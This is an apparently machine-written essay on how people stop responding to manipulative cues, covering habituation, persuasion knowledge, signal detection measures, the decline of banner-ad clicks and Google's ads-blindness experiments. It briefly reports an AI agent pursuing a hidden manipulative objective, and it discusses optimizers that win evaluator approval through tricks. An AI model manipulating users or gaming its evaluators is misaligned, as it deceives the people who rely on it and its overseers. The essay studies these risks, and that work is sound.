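# How people learn to resist manipulation, and whether they can keep pace with automated search

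## How people stop responding to a trick

Resistance to manipulation is people's tendency to respond less over time to messages and cues that sway them for reasons unrelated to truth or their own benefit. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how responses fade with repetition. In the 1990s, marketing scholars took up the related question of what buyers know about selling and how they use that knowledge. The subject now also applies to AI, because companies train and select AI systems partly on human judgements, and a system may earn high ratings through a trick.

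An *exploit* is a message, format or cue that reliably changes people's judgement or behaviour for reasons unrelated to its truth or its value to them. A countdown clock on a shopping page is an exploit if it resets whenever someone reloads the page. The *decay* of an exploit is the fall in its effect as people encounter it or hear about it. *Adaptation* is any change in people, institutions or customs that makes an exploit less effective.

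The nearest technical comparison is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a classifier (a program that sorts images, say, into categories) gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. A classifier in use normally has fixed parameters, so it will keep getting the same altered image wrong until its developers retrain it on such images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that alterations designed to fool machine-vision models also sway human judgements, though far less than they sway the models. The larger difference is that people can learn from a single experience. A shopper who reloads the page and sees the countdown clock jump back to ten minutes may never believe such a clock again.

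### Four ways an exploit loses force

The simplest way people stop responding to a trick is *habituation*, in which repetition alone weakens the response to a stimulus, even if the person never judges it deceptive. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, exclude declines caused by changes in the senses or muscles, so a weaker response from a dazzled eye does not count. Researchers broadly agree on the main features of habituation. The response often falls exponentially towards a floor, and it falls faster when the stimulus is repeated more frequently. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while, but after several rounds of repetition and rest it falls faster than it did at first. According to the list in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response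 pathways*, habituation also spreads to other stimuli that share elements with the repeated one, and a novel stimulus can bring the old response back.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues explain most of this with a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner. A stimulus activates a set of elements in memory, which then enter a refractory state and recover slowly. Responses fade within a session because fewer elements can respond when the stimulus appears again. In one simulation, the second response peaked at about half the height of the first. To explain fading that lasts from one session to the next, the model adds an association between the stimulus and its setting, so that the setting alone puts some of the elements into the refractory state before the stimulus appears. If this is right, a reader who no longer notices the box at the top of a news page might well notice the same box in the middle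 of a recipe. An honest notice placed in the box on the news page would also go unread along with the advertisements, because the process doesn't depend on whether the content is honest.

People can learn from a bad outcome only if they find out that the message misled them, and find out soon enough to connect the loss with the message. A buyer whose parcel never arrives learns something about that shop, but one who pays a fifth too much because of fake reviews may be content for years, and may even come to trust reviews more.

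People who learn from feedback in the ordinary way can also learn the wrong lesson, even when all the feedback is true. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether it had earned a reward. A program trained to make people prefer one square decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward. Although the program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, the 157 participants picked the target square 70% of the time. Simulations showed that the program put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that square and so unlikely to see them.

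A person can also discount a message because they recognise the tactic. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and methods. They used the term *persuasion knowledge* for a person's beliefs about how others try to persuade, which the person uses to recognise and discount an attempt. The model also includes knowledge of the persuader and of the topic. Suppose a gym offers someone a membership "at this price today only". Persuasion knowledge here is the belief that one-day offers exist to hurry people. Knowledge of the persuader might be that the salesman works on commission, and knowledge of the topic is what other gyms in town charge. According to the summary in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people who know little about the topic rely more on persuasion knowledge.

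The model centres on what Friestad and Wright call the change-of-meaning principle. Once a customer recognises "today only" as a tactic, they take the words as information about the salesman rather than about the price. To recognise the tactic, they need a category that it fits, such as "hurrying the customer". People learn these categories from experience, from watching others and from the surrounding culture, and they keep learning new ones in adulthood as sellers bring in new tactics. They can also learn a category before they meet the trick. This is the idea behind *inoculation*, or prebunking, which warns people of a manipulation and shows them a weakened example of it in advance.

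If tactics lose force as they become known, the results of an experiment on what persuades people may not hold in the next decade. Resistance can also become too broad. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how people may carry a bad reaction from one case to the next until it becomes a stereotype such as "all advertising is untruthful". A customer who believes this recognises every trick but also mistakes many honest claims for tricks.

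The remaining way is collective and takes time. Through gossip, people learn from victims about tricks they have never met themselves. Laws can ban a trick or force the sender to disclose it, and spam filters remove it before anyone reads it. Customs change too, but this is harder to measure. In *The Pleasures of Persuasion*, the essayist Postrel describes a mid-century soap advertisement in which a woman raves about being covered in cream, and says that readers in the 1990s could only laugh at it. She credits the advertising men of that era with making consumers "increasingly immune" to the advertisers' own favourite techniques. This is a critic's reading of one advertisement, without measurements, but it describes how a whole public can come to find a pitch laughable, a change that hour-long experiments cannot detect.

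Unlike the other kinds of protection, a law or a filter can leave a person's own judgement unchanged, so the trick may work as well as ever if the filter is removed. Some newer tools try to protect users by informing their judgement instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an AI agent that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, a tool called DISARM disclosed the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted towards the agent's objective 78% less than those of people without the tool, and they rated the agent as less reliable and its advice as more biased.

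That is a large effect, but both groups in the comparison were talking to a manipulative agent, so the low ratings were deserved. The 78% figure doesn't measure how the same people would have rated an honest agent with the same sort of labels.

### Better judgement, or only more suspicion

Suppose people read a mixture of honest and fake messages and call each one honest or fake. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of the fakes that they call fake. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of the honest messages that they call fake. A rise in H alone doesn't show that a training course works, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by calling everything fake. Stafford makes this point about research on prebunking in *Helping people spot misinformation*. The debate over whether prebunking works has largely been about this problem.

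Signal detection theory, which emerged from studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. It assumes that every message leaves a stronger or weaker impression of fakeness, and that the person says "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. It also assumes that impressions from honest messages follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while those from fakes follow a curve of the same shape centred further up the scale, at a point called d′ ("d-prime"). The further apart the curves are, the less they overlap and the easier the task is. So d′ measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell deceptive messages from honest ones.

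Now put the threshold at k. The function z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. It follows that z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the one from the other makes the threshold drop out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*Response bias* is a general leaning towards calling items deceptive, or honest, whatever they are. Its measure, the criterion c, is the distance between the threshold and the neutral point, which lies halfway between the two curves at d′/2:

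c = k − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A c of zero means no leaning, and a negative c means a leaning towards "fake". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that is useful for checking the formulas. With the curves 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false alarm rate is 30.85%, which gives a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50.

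In an invented example, an office tests its staff on 100 fake emails and 100 honest ones. They label 69 of the fakes and 31 of the honest emails as fake. Half the staff then take a course on checking the sender's address, while the other half hear a talk about colleagues who lost their savings. Afterwards, each group catches 84 of the 100 fakes.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
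| After the address course | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| After the frightening talk | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The address course doubles d′, to 0.994 − (−0.994) = 1.99. After the talk, d′ is still 0.994 − 0 = 0.99, and only the threshold has changed. Staff who heard the talk now classify slightly fewer emails correctly, 134 of the 200 compared with 138 at the start.

The damage grows when fakes are rare, as they usually are outside a test. If 50 of every 1,000 emails are fake and the rates stay as in the table, people who have heard the talk catch seven or eight more fakes than before but also reject about 180 more honest emails, roughly 24 for every extra fake caught. Moving the threshold may still be sensible if a fake can empty a bank account and a rejected honest email leads to a phone call. After the address course, by contrast, the same people would reject about 140 fewer honest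 emails than before.

Confusing response bias with the ability to discriminate leads to wrong remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, which alarmed their profession until researchers found that differing response biases were part of the cause. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold for rejecting an item has moved, not because they have become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

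The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread, which often looks doubtful. If people rate each item on a scale instead of answering yes or no, researchers can plot H against F for many thresholds at once. The area under the resulting ROC curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting, and it does not depend on where any one person sets the threshold. *Beyond Belief* (2026) used this area in tests on language models, not people. Like the frightening talk, several interventions against misinformation changed one Llama model's threshold but barely affected how well it sorted items. They moved the criterion by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed the area by less than 0.005.

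### Half-lives, of one trick and of a family

How fast an exploit decays is easiest to express as a *half-life*: the number of exposures, or the length of time, in which its effect falls by half. If the effect starts at E₀ and falls exponentially towards zero with a half-life of h exposures, then after n exposures it is

E(n) = E₀ × (1/2)^(n/h)

If a sound makes 40% of people look up at first and the effect has a half-life of five exposures, 20% will look up after five exposures and 10% after ten. When the effect levels off above zero, the half-life describes only the part that fades. Some habituation is closer to a straight line than to an exponential decline, and a single half-life is then only a rough summary.

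The right unit for measuring how quickly a trick stops working depends on the cause. Exposures per person suit habituation, while calendar time suits gossip and law, which can weaken a trick even for people who have never encountered it. The spacing of exposures also matters, because a habituated response partly recovers with rest, so five exposures in an hour may not have the same effect as five in a year.

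A group's average response can also decline smoothly when no individual's does. Suppose that at each exposure, 13% of the people still responding see through the trick and stop for good, while the rest respond as strongly as before. The share still responding after n exposures is 0.87 to the power n, which again halves about every five exposures. A graph of the group's response would look the same if everyone gradually lost interest. A pause in exposure would distinguish the two cases, because people who had habituated would start responding again, while most of those who had seen through the trick would not.

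A short half-life for one trick is weak evidence that people are becoming safer, because variants of the trick may still work. A fraudulent letter about a particular widow and bank can become useless within months, while similar letters about a different widow go on making money. Whether the whole family of tricks decays depends on *transfer*, meaning protection against tricks a person has not met or learned about before. With no transfer, each new variant starts at full strength, and the family can last as long as somebody keeps writing variants. If each variant starts with 90% of the force of the one before, the family's starting effect halves after about seven variants.

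### When an optimizer chooses the messages

Swindlers and advertisers find new variants of a trick by hand. An *optimizer* is a process that tries many variants and keeps the ones that score best. Here, the score depends on how people respond. An optimizer can work without anyone knowing why a variant succeeds or intending to deceive. An *evaluator* is a person whose judgement developers use to train, select or approve AI output. If evaluators give confident answers higher marks whether or not the answers are correct, an optimizer will tend to produce confident answers.

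The two-squares experiment is an early example of such a search. Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow and required too many trials, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a stand-in, a neural network fitted to the choices of 484 earlier participants. The stand-in imitated how people learn from rewards within a session, but its parameters stayed frozen, so it learned nothing from one session to the next, however often the adversary beat it. Real participants faced only the finished strategy. It worked somewhat less well on them than on the stand-in (70% against 76.4%), but still far above an even split.

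Choosing between squares is very different from judging an essay or a piece of code, and it gave the participants very little to recognise or warn one another about. Evaluators at work can have more information, since they may see thousands of outputs, compare notes and get instructions about known tricks. But an optimizer can switch to new tricks, and evaluators may rarely find out which of the answers they approved were wrong. Does adaptation protect evaluators when an optimizer chooses what they see?

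## Web banners and the fall in click-through rates since 1994

On 27 October 1994 the website HotWired, an offshoot of *Wired* magazine, went online with a dozen or so banner advertisements across the top of its pages. The best remembered, bought by the telephone company AT&T, read "Have you ever clicked your mouse right here?" followed by "You will." Clicking it led to a page of links to art museums. A banner that offers readers something they want is not an exploit, but the early banners also drew clicks unrelated to the value of what they offered, from people who had no idea what they were.

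A banner's *click-through rate* is the share of its showings that lead to a click. Some accounts give the AT&T banner's rate as 44% and others as 78%, both from memory. CBS News' *The First Banner Ads, Fifteen Years Later* (2009) took the 78% from an anniversary post by the advertising executive Frank D'Angelo. G.M. O'Connell, who founded AT&T's agency Modem Media, gave 44% as the initial rate in Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, eighteen years after the event. In Internet History Podcast's *This Is The’s World’s First Banner Ad* (2014), his former colleague Joe McCambley recalled a rate around 80% for two or three weeks and then about 44% for two months or more, which would explain both figures. Andrew Anker, who ran HotWired, said in the same interviews that he didn't remember the number and doubted that anyone else did, though he too thought many of the ads had started at 70% to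 80%. He also recalled that well into 1995 his staff considered a banner bad if its rate was below 2%, which would be a strangely low threshold if 44% was ordinary.

The original counts were also crude, so neither figure is a safe starting point for a decay curve. According to Digiday's *‘The beginning of a giant industry’*, HotWired had no cookies and no advertising software. Its staff counted lines in the server's log file and could not easily tell five people from one person clicking five times.

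### How far the rate fell

Averages over many banners are a better guide. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen reported 2% for 1995, 0.5% for October 1998 and 0.2% for May 2000. The 0.2% is probably too low for banners in general. *Effects of Configuration and Exposure Levels on Responses to Web Advertisements* (Chandon, Chtourou and Fortin, 2003) cites 0.34% for March 2000 from the audience-measurement firm NetRatings, and InternetNews' *Study* gives the firm's June figure as 0.45%. NetRatings also published a figure of 0.22%, but ClickZ's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* describes it as the average for "the top banners". Nielsen's 0.2% may be the same number.

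DoubleClick, a company that delivered advertisements to websites and counted the clicks, measured click-through rates of 0.48% and 0.43% in the first two quarters of 2004, according to ClickZ's *DoubleClick*. Its competitor DG MediaMind gave an average of 0.1% for both 2011 and 2012. That figure appears in *Beating Banner Blindness* (2014), a report by Infolinks, which sells its own advertising formats, but SiliconANGLE's *New Research* (2011) gives a similar rate of 0.09%. *Happy 20th Birthday, Banner Ads. Now, Please, Retire* (2014), a MediaPost opinion column, gives 0.08% without a source.

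Click-through rates fell from 2% to 0.5% in a little over three years, a half-life of about a year and a half. The further fall to 0.1% took some thirteen years, a half-life of more than five. These numbers are rough because different firms counted different advertisements, but a single exponential plainly doesn't fit them. One drop looks too fast to be explained by learning. ClickZ's *Click-Through As The Wrong Metric* noted that NetRatings' average fell from 1.3% to just above 0.5% between May and November 1998. For learning to explain this, a whole population would have had to lose more than half its response in six months. A change in the mix of advertisements or in the people NetRatings tracked seems at least as likely.

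In 1996 DoubleClick also studied how viewers respond to seeing the same banner repeatedly. The chance of a click fell from 2.7% on the first exposure to under 1% by the fourth, halving about every two exposures. It then levelled off, according to ClickZ's *Rethinking Low Frequency Caps*, and many media planners concluded that nobody should see a banner more than three times.

DoubleClick called this burnout, but most of the curve can arise without anyone tiring of the banner. Suppose 9% of viewers want the product. At each showing, 30% of those who want it and haven't yet clicked do so, and they never click that banner again. The click rate is then 2.7% at the first showing, 1.9% at the second, 1.3% at the third and 0.9% at the fourth, because many of the interested people have already clicked. Whether burnout comes from boredom or from running out of interested viewers, it applies to one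 banner at a time. If the click rate returns to its starting level with each new banner, burnout can't explain a falling average over several years, unless advertisers were repeating each banner more often.

### What people miss when they search

In 1998 the psychologists Benway and Lane published experiments in which people had to find particular facts on a website. Clicking a large, colourful banner was the quickest way to reach some of the facts, but the great majority of people didn't use it. A second experiment varied the banners' position, colours, animation and likeness to advertising. Afterwards, 55 of 71 participants could not recognise banners that would have helped them. Benway (1998) named this *banner blindness*, and found that people missed banners more often when they were high on the page, away from the other links.

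A learned aversion to advertisements does not fully explain this, because in Benway's thesis, *Banner blindness*, people also overlooked small plain-text banners that looked very unlike advertising. They concentrated on the part of the page where the links were, and a brightly coloured background behind one item in that list did attract them. In *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design* (Internetworking, 1999), the cognitive scientist Don Norman offered an explanation that he called untested. He suggested that people carry a mental outline of a web page, a *schema*, and look for links where links usually are, much as someone looking for lost glasses checks the floor but not the ceiling.

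A later experiment showed the same banners to readers with different purposes. Thirty-two students used a research centre's website for 15 minutes while 16 animated banners appeared one after another, each for 45 seconds, in an always-visible part of the window. Half the students had a list of questions to answer from the site, and the other half browsed freely. After a short break, the browsers could name an average of 1.00 advertised companies or products each, and the searchers 0.06, or one correct answer among all 16 of them. The browsers also remembered more pictures and colours, 1.87 against 0.63, though not significantly more of the slogans. When the students rated how sure they were of having seen each banner, on a scale from 0 to 4, the browsers averaged 1.52 and the searchers 0.75. The rating test apparently included no unfamiliar banners, so, unlike the recall test, it can't separate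 a better memory from a greater readiness to say yes.

People's purpose alone can therefore change what they notice, even if their opinion of advertisers stays the same. If people came to use the web more for looking things up, clicks would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything about banners. But people who are searching sometimes do notice banners. Bayles (2000), in *Just How 'Blind' Are We to Advertising Banners on the Web?*, gave 35 students search tasks on two pages with a banner in the middle of each, and 74% of them later picked out both banners. They did four tasks on each page with the banner in view, whereas Benway and Lane's participants were moving through a site.

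### Learning and its rivals

Crowding could also have lowered the rate. HotWired sold one advertisement per section, and if later pages carried five, the same reader's clicks would have been divided among more advertisements. *The Decade in Online Advertising* (Bruner, 2005) reports that from late 2003 to late 2004, page views on the 20 largest advertising sites rose 5% while the number of display advertisements on such sites fell 13%. That works out at about 17% fewer advertisements per page, yet DoubleClick's click rate slipped during the first half of 2004. This is only weak evidence against crowding, since the period is short and the formats were changing too.

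The audience also changed. Rick Boyce, who sold HotWired's first banners, guessed that most of the early clicks came from businesspeople studying the new medium for their own plans. Click rates did differ between groups. In NetRatings' figures for June 2000, children under 12 clicked on 0.87% of banners, 12- to 17-year-olds on 0.19% and 18- to 20-year-olds on 0.11%. If the users of 1995 had kept clicking at 2% and newcomers had never clicked, newcomers would have needed to account for three-quarters of all showings to bring the average down to 0.5%, which is plausible for a medium growing that fast. But newcomers probably noticed banners more than experienced users did. Chandon and colleagues mention eye-tracking studies in which the chance of seeing a banner fell with expertise, so an influx of beginners should have held the average up.

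The banners' fading novelty and a drop in mistaken clicks probably explain much of the collapse in the first months. Otto Timmons, who worked on the AT&T banner, said that people didn't know it was an advertisement. McCambley remembered consumers clicking all over the page to find out what was clickable. They would stop doing this once they knew what a link looked like, but that is learning about web pages rather than about persuasion. When only one showing in a thousand gets a click, even rare accidental clicks could make up a good part of the total, in which case deliberate clicking has fallen further than the average click-through rate.

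Click-through rates varied enormously between banners, even within a single month. In June 2000, when the average was 0.45%, a banner with a contest for a free backpack got clicks from 20.35% of the teenagers who saw it. NetRatings' researchers described teenagers as jaded by advertising, but this result shows that a group with a very low average could still notice a banner and respond to an offer it liked. It was the month's best result in that age group, so it can't settle whether banners in general had become worse.

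The main evidence that people did learn is where they expect to find advertisements on a page. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* cites work from 2001 in which experienced users and novices both expected them at the top, though novices had a vaguer idea of where. By 2006 people were as likely to expect them on the right as at the top. In the study's own experiment, 54 students looked for facts on a travel site about Hawaii. Some of the facts appeared only in text advertisements. Students found 88% of the facts in the main text, 56% of those in advertisements at the top and 37% of those in advertisements at the side. Their habit of ignoring advertisements made them miss information they needed, even when nobody was trying to mislead them.

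For some of the students, the researchers swapped the side advertisements with the navigation menu on the left. This drew extra glances to the advertisements for only one task longer than the usual layout did. By the third task, after about 90 seconds on the site, these students had adjusted to the menu's new place, and they never got better at finding facts in the side advertisements. Students with the usual layout did improve, apparently because they discovered that the side advertisements were useful. Since people's attention adjusted in both directions within one sitting, learning is a credible cause of the long decline in click-through rates. Measuring how much of the decline it caused requires showing more or worse advertisements to randomly chosen users and following them over time, as Google later did with search advertisements.

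### Where the advertisers went

Fewer clicks don't prove that banners had stopped influencing people. INFORMS's *O.R. Study Faults Reliance on Click-Through Rates to Assess Banner Ads* (2002) describes research that matched individual shoppers' exposure to banners with what they later spent. In the second quarter of 2004, while clicks fell, DoubleClick's measured rate of delayed responses rose from 0.59% to 0.73%, although DoubleClick conceded that this measure might not be entirely accurate.

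Advertisers tried to regain attention by making banners larger, and an industry study that Microsoft publicised found the new sizes 25% more effective at raising brand awareness and similar measures. They also animated banners. This made no difference to the searchers in Benway's experiments, but Chandon and colleagues found that animation affected click rates in ordinary use. Plain text worked for a while, and an eye-tracking study by the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, reported in ClickZ's *Research*, found that people read text advertisements more often than graphical ones. But Owens, Chaparro and Palmer (2011) found in *Text Advertising Blindness* that searchers overlooked text advertisements too, especially on the right of the page.

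Chandon and colleagues analysed 1,258 placements that one agency had bought for 77 clients over a year, and found that "trick banners" drew more clicks. These pose as something else, such as a warning from the reader's own computer. Whether an advertisement was a trick banner was the strongest influence on clicks. It accounted for about a quarter of the variation in click rates and had a stronger effect than size, motion or the words "click here". Whatever people had learned about banners gave them little protection against disguised ones.

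Search advertisements are less deceptive, but they also resemble the content around them. Each has a title, a short description and a link, like an unpaid result, plus a small label marking it as an advertisement. In a 2005 survey by the Pew research organisation, 38% of people who used search engines knew that some results were paid for, and 47% of those said they could always tell which. So about 18% of all searchers knew about paid results and said they could always identify them.

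Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, tested whether a plainer label would help. They asked people to find shops selling an air mattress and treatments for leukaemia, and secretly altered the labels on the live results pages. With "Paid Advertisement", people clicked on 25% fewer advertisements than with "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than with "Ads". These percentages depend on adjustments for age, education, income and other traits. The raw averages were 1.90 clicks per person with "Paid Advertisement", 2.31 with "Sponsored links" and 1.99 with "Ads", so the unadjusted reductions are 18% and only 4%. Random assignment should have made such adjustments matter less, and the comparison with "Ads" looks especially fragile. But clicks on unpaid results didn't change significantly, and people who saw "Paid Advertisement" counted the advertisements they had clicked more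 accurately. Both findings suggest that the label helped people tell advertisements from other results, rather than just making them warier of every link.

Publishers have gone further with "native" advertisements, which match the style of the site they appear on. The MediaPost columnist who wanted to retire the banner in 2014 saw promise in them. Edelman and Gilchrist's results may not apply to an advertisement the length of a news article, where a reader might forget the label or never see it.

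By 2011 search advertising brought in 47% of online advertising revenue, while the average banner got about one click per thousand showings. So the manipulation had mostly moved to places where what people had learned about banners was little help. Edelman and Gilchrist interviewed experienced web users, most of them with advanced degrees, who were sure that a search engine's advertisements were all on the right-hand side of the page and didn't know about the ones directly above the results.

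## Google's experiments on users learning to ignore search ads

Banner click rates alone couldn't show how much of their long fall came from learning, but Google could measure learning directly using the text advertisements on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe the method and results in *Focus on the Long-Term*. They call a fall in users' underlying willingness to click on advertisements *ads blindness*, and a rise *ads sightedness*. Benway's term "banner blindness" meant a failure to notice banners, whereas these terms cover any lasting change in clicking, whatever goes on in the user's head.

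### Why an ordinary A/B test isn't enough

An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a page and compares what they do. Say version A has two ads and version B has three. Clicks per ad will probably be lower on B from the first hour, before users have learned anything, because the third ad tends to be a worse match in a worse position. If the users who get B also lose interest in ads over the next three months, their click rate falls further, and the test combines both effects in a single number.

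Comparing the first week of the test with the last doesn't solve this, because the immediate effect also drifts with the season and with other changes to the site. The researchers' summary, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, reports that learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, so even a slight drift can hide them. The researchers tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

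People sometimes learn fast enough for an ordinary test to detect it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a trial on the MSN home page in which a button that used to lead to the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. Some people kept clicking it because they expected the old result. As they learned, the difference in clicks between the two versions shrank rapidly from day to day, and the experimenters stopped the trial early to avoid annoying people. If they had judged the button on its first day, they might have mistaken confused clicks for a sign that people liked it. People notice immediately when a button opens the wrong program, but they learn much less from an irrelevant ad and need to see many before their habits change.

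### Two ways to isolate the learning

Google's engineers already used A/A tests, in which two groups get identical pages, to check their experiments for hidden bias. Hohnhold and colleagues ran one straight after an A/B test, keeping the same users in the same groups, and called it the *post-period*. Both groups saw the same pages on the same days, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what they had seen during the A/B test. A similar test beforehand checked that the groups started out alike.

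This method gives an answer only after the treatment has ended, which can take months. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group that also got version B, but they redrew its members at random every day from a large pool of users who otherwise got A. On any given day, both groups see the same page and differ only in their histories, because the fixed group has seen B since the start while the redrawn group has almost always seen A before. Google recognised users by cookies, small files that identify a browser, and the researchers named this design the cookie cookie-day comparison.

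The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose version B eventually makes people 8% less willing to click, and half of that change happens in the first 30 days. Around day 60, holiday shopping raises click rates and widens the immediate gap between the two pages.

| Day | Clicks per ad, version A | Version B, fixed group | Version B, redrawn daily | Fixed group compared with A | Fixed group compared with redrawn group |
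|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8.00% | 8.0% | −20.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 7.68% | 8.0% | −23.2% | −4% |
| 60 | 12.0% | 8.46% | 9.0% | −29.5% | −6% |
| 90 | 10.0% | 7.44% | 8.0% | −25.6% | −7% |

In the ordinary A/B comparison, the damage seems to peak at day 60 and then partly reverse. Comparing with the redrawn group instead removes the holiday effect and shows a steady loss of willingness to click. If everyone gets version A in a post-period that starts after day 90, the control group at first clicks on 10.0% of advertisements and the former B group on 9.3%, the same 7% gap. The gap then shrinks as people get used to the lighter page. If they recover as fast as they learned, the gap will be about 6% after a week, so the researchers need to measure it promptly.

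### Learning that follows quality

Google's long studies usually lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of advertisements or to the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If C is the eventual change and β the learning rate, the change after t days is

C(t) = C × (1 − e^(−βt))

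The size of C depended on the quality of the ads people saw, but a single β fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The old habit therefore has the same half-life, ln 2/β, whatever the change. This shared rate lets researchers estimate the final level before people reach it. In the invented example, with its 30-day half-life, people have made just over a quarter of the adjustment after two weeks and 87.5% by day 90, so a 7% loss at that point implies an eventual 8%. That half-life is only an illustration, but according to internal Google slides (2023), an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company, such effects usually take weeks to become observable.

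People became more or less likely to click on advertisements depending on the quality of those they had seen or clicked on before, including their relevance and the quality of the page behind the link. They seem to have been learning from outcomes, clicking more when clicks tended to lead somewhere useful. Habituation is a less likely explanation. Repetition alone could explain why people ignore advertisements more when Google shows more of them, and why they recover somewhat when it shows fewer. It doesn't explain why the page behind the link should matter, since people see that page only after clicking.

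The learning is also reversible, as Google found when it reduced the number of ads on phones. It introduced one of the cuts over ten weeks, adding a tenth of the traffic each week, and kept some users on the old version for comparison. The click rate in each weekly group jumped at once, because the remaining ads were better, and then kept climbing. On any given day, the groups with the new version saw the same pages but had been seeing them for different lengths of time, so the differences between their click rates measured learning. The essayist Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, puts the total rise at no more than about 20%. That includes the immediate jump, so the learned part was smaller.

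This kind of learning hurts honest advertisers, because people who had seen poor ads became less willing to click on ads in general, including good ones. In signal detection terms, ad blindness looks more like a higher threshold for clicking than a better ability to tell good ads from bad, although click rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

Google found no statistically significant learned effect on how many people used its search engine or how many tasks they brought to it. Hohnhold and colleagues suspected this was because Google already paid attention to quality, and mentioned experiments on other sites in which learning did affect overall use. According to The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023), a Google witness later cited their 2015 paper in court as evidence that a heavier ad load "makes users go away". That claim is stronger than the paper's finding for Google's own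 search page, which was a change in clicking without a significant loss of users.

### Putting a price on resistance

An optimizer that picks pages by their revenue in a two-week test will tend to add advertisements, because the extra income arrives immediately, while most of the decline in users' willingness to click comes after the test has ended. A short test can also favor changes that make the product worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People have to search more often to find what they want, so the number of searches rises at first, and people leave only later.

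In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear, so that it took account of the long-term effect of showing each one. The slides from the antitrust case give a simple form of the score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − blindness cost

If an advertiser bids $2 a click and Google predicts that 3% of viewers will click, the ad should earn 6 cents each time it is shown. If the blindness cost is 7 cents, the ad's score is negative and Google is better off leaving the space empty. Google can't wait three months to evaluate every small change, so it used the long studies to build models that predict learning from measurements available immediately. The researchers had few studies to build the models from, and several of those tested similar changes. They warned that the usual statistical checks could make such models look more accurate than they were.

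The slides describe a project called Melting Pot, in which Google drastically reduced the number of advertisements by raising the minimum they had to reach in the auction. Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. A two-week test would have missed the recovery, and a team judged on its results would have cancelled the project. Users' learning may not explain the whole recovery, because advertisers could also have changed their bids during those months. Experiments that randomise users are badly suited to measuring how advertisers react.

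On phones, Google cut the number of advertisements by about half over two years and estimated that its long-term revenue would rise. Gwern tried to work out what this implies from the paper's breakdown of revenue:

revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

If the number of advertisements is halved and clicks per advertisement rise by 18%, revenue falls to 59% of what it was, so the other terms together would have to rise by 69% to make up the difference. He guessed that people were doing 50% to 70% more searches, which looks far too high. The 18% comes from one of the cuts, while the halving took several, and the price per click may also have risen. Melting Pot was a different set of cuts, but its learned effect on the number of searches was only about 0.4%, according to the slides.

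*User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) works out how an auction should choose advertisements when those shown today change how willing the user is to click tomorrow. The best auction adjusts each advertisement's immediate value by its effect on later revenue. Suppose each search earns 1 cent on average, and the company values income from each search at 99% of the same income from the one before. All later searches are then worth 99 cents today, so an advertisement that permanently makes someone 1% less willing to click costs about 1 cent, as much as an average search earns. The adjustment can also be positive, so a good advertisement may be worth showing even if it loses money today.

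An individual advertiser has little reason to make this calculation, because it may never reach the same person again. If its misleading advertisement puts people off, most of the loss falls on other advertisers and on Google. This may be part of why people learned to ignore banner advertisements, since many companies sold them and none bore the whole loss.

Even a long test measures only the resistance that people develop. If borrowers never compare rates, an ad for an overpriced loan may keep getting clicks, and scoring an optimizer on long-term revenue would not lead it to drop the ad.

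### How far the results reach

Cookies don't correspond exactly to people. Someone who deletes their cookies or switches between a laptop and a phone can end up in both groups, which makes the experiments underestimate learning. People who keep the same cookie for months may also be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubted that such biases explained their results, because it's hard to see why the biases would vary with the quality of the advertisements. They also found that larger changes to the advertisements produced larger changes in behaviour.

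All their curves are population averages, so they can't show whether everyone clicked a little less or a few people stopped clicking altogether.

The models also worked only for changes in the number and quality of advertisements. The researchers found it much harder to predict the effects of changes to the page's design, which includes the labels and colours that separate advertisements from unpaid results. The finding that users learn to click or ignore advertisements depending on their quality may therefore not hold when a site disguises its advertisements better.

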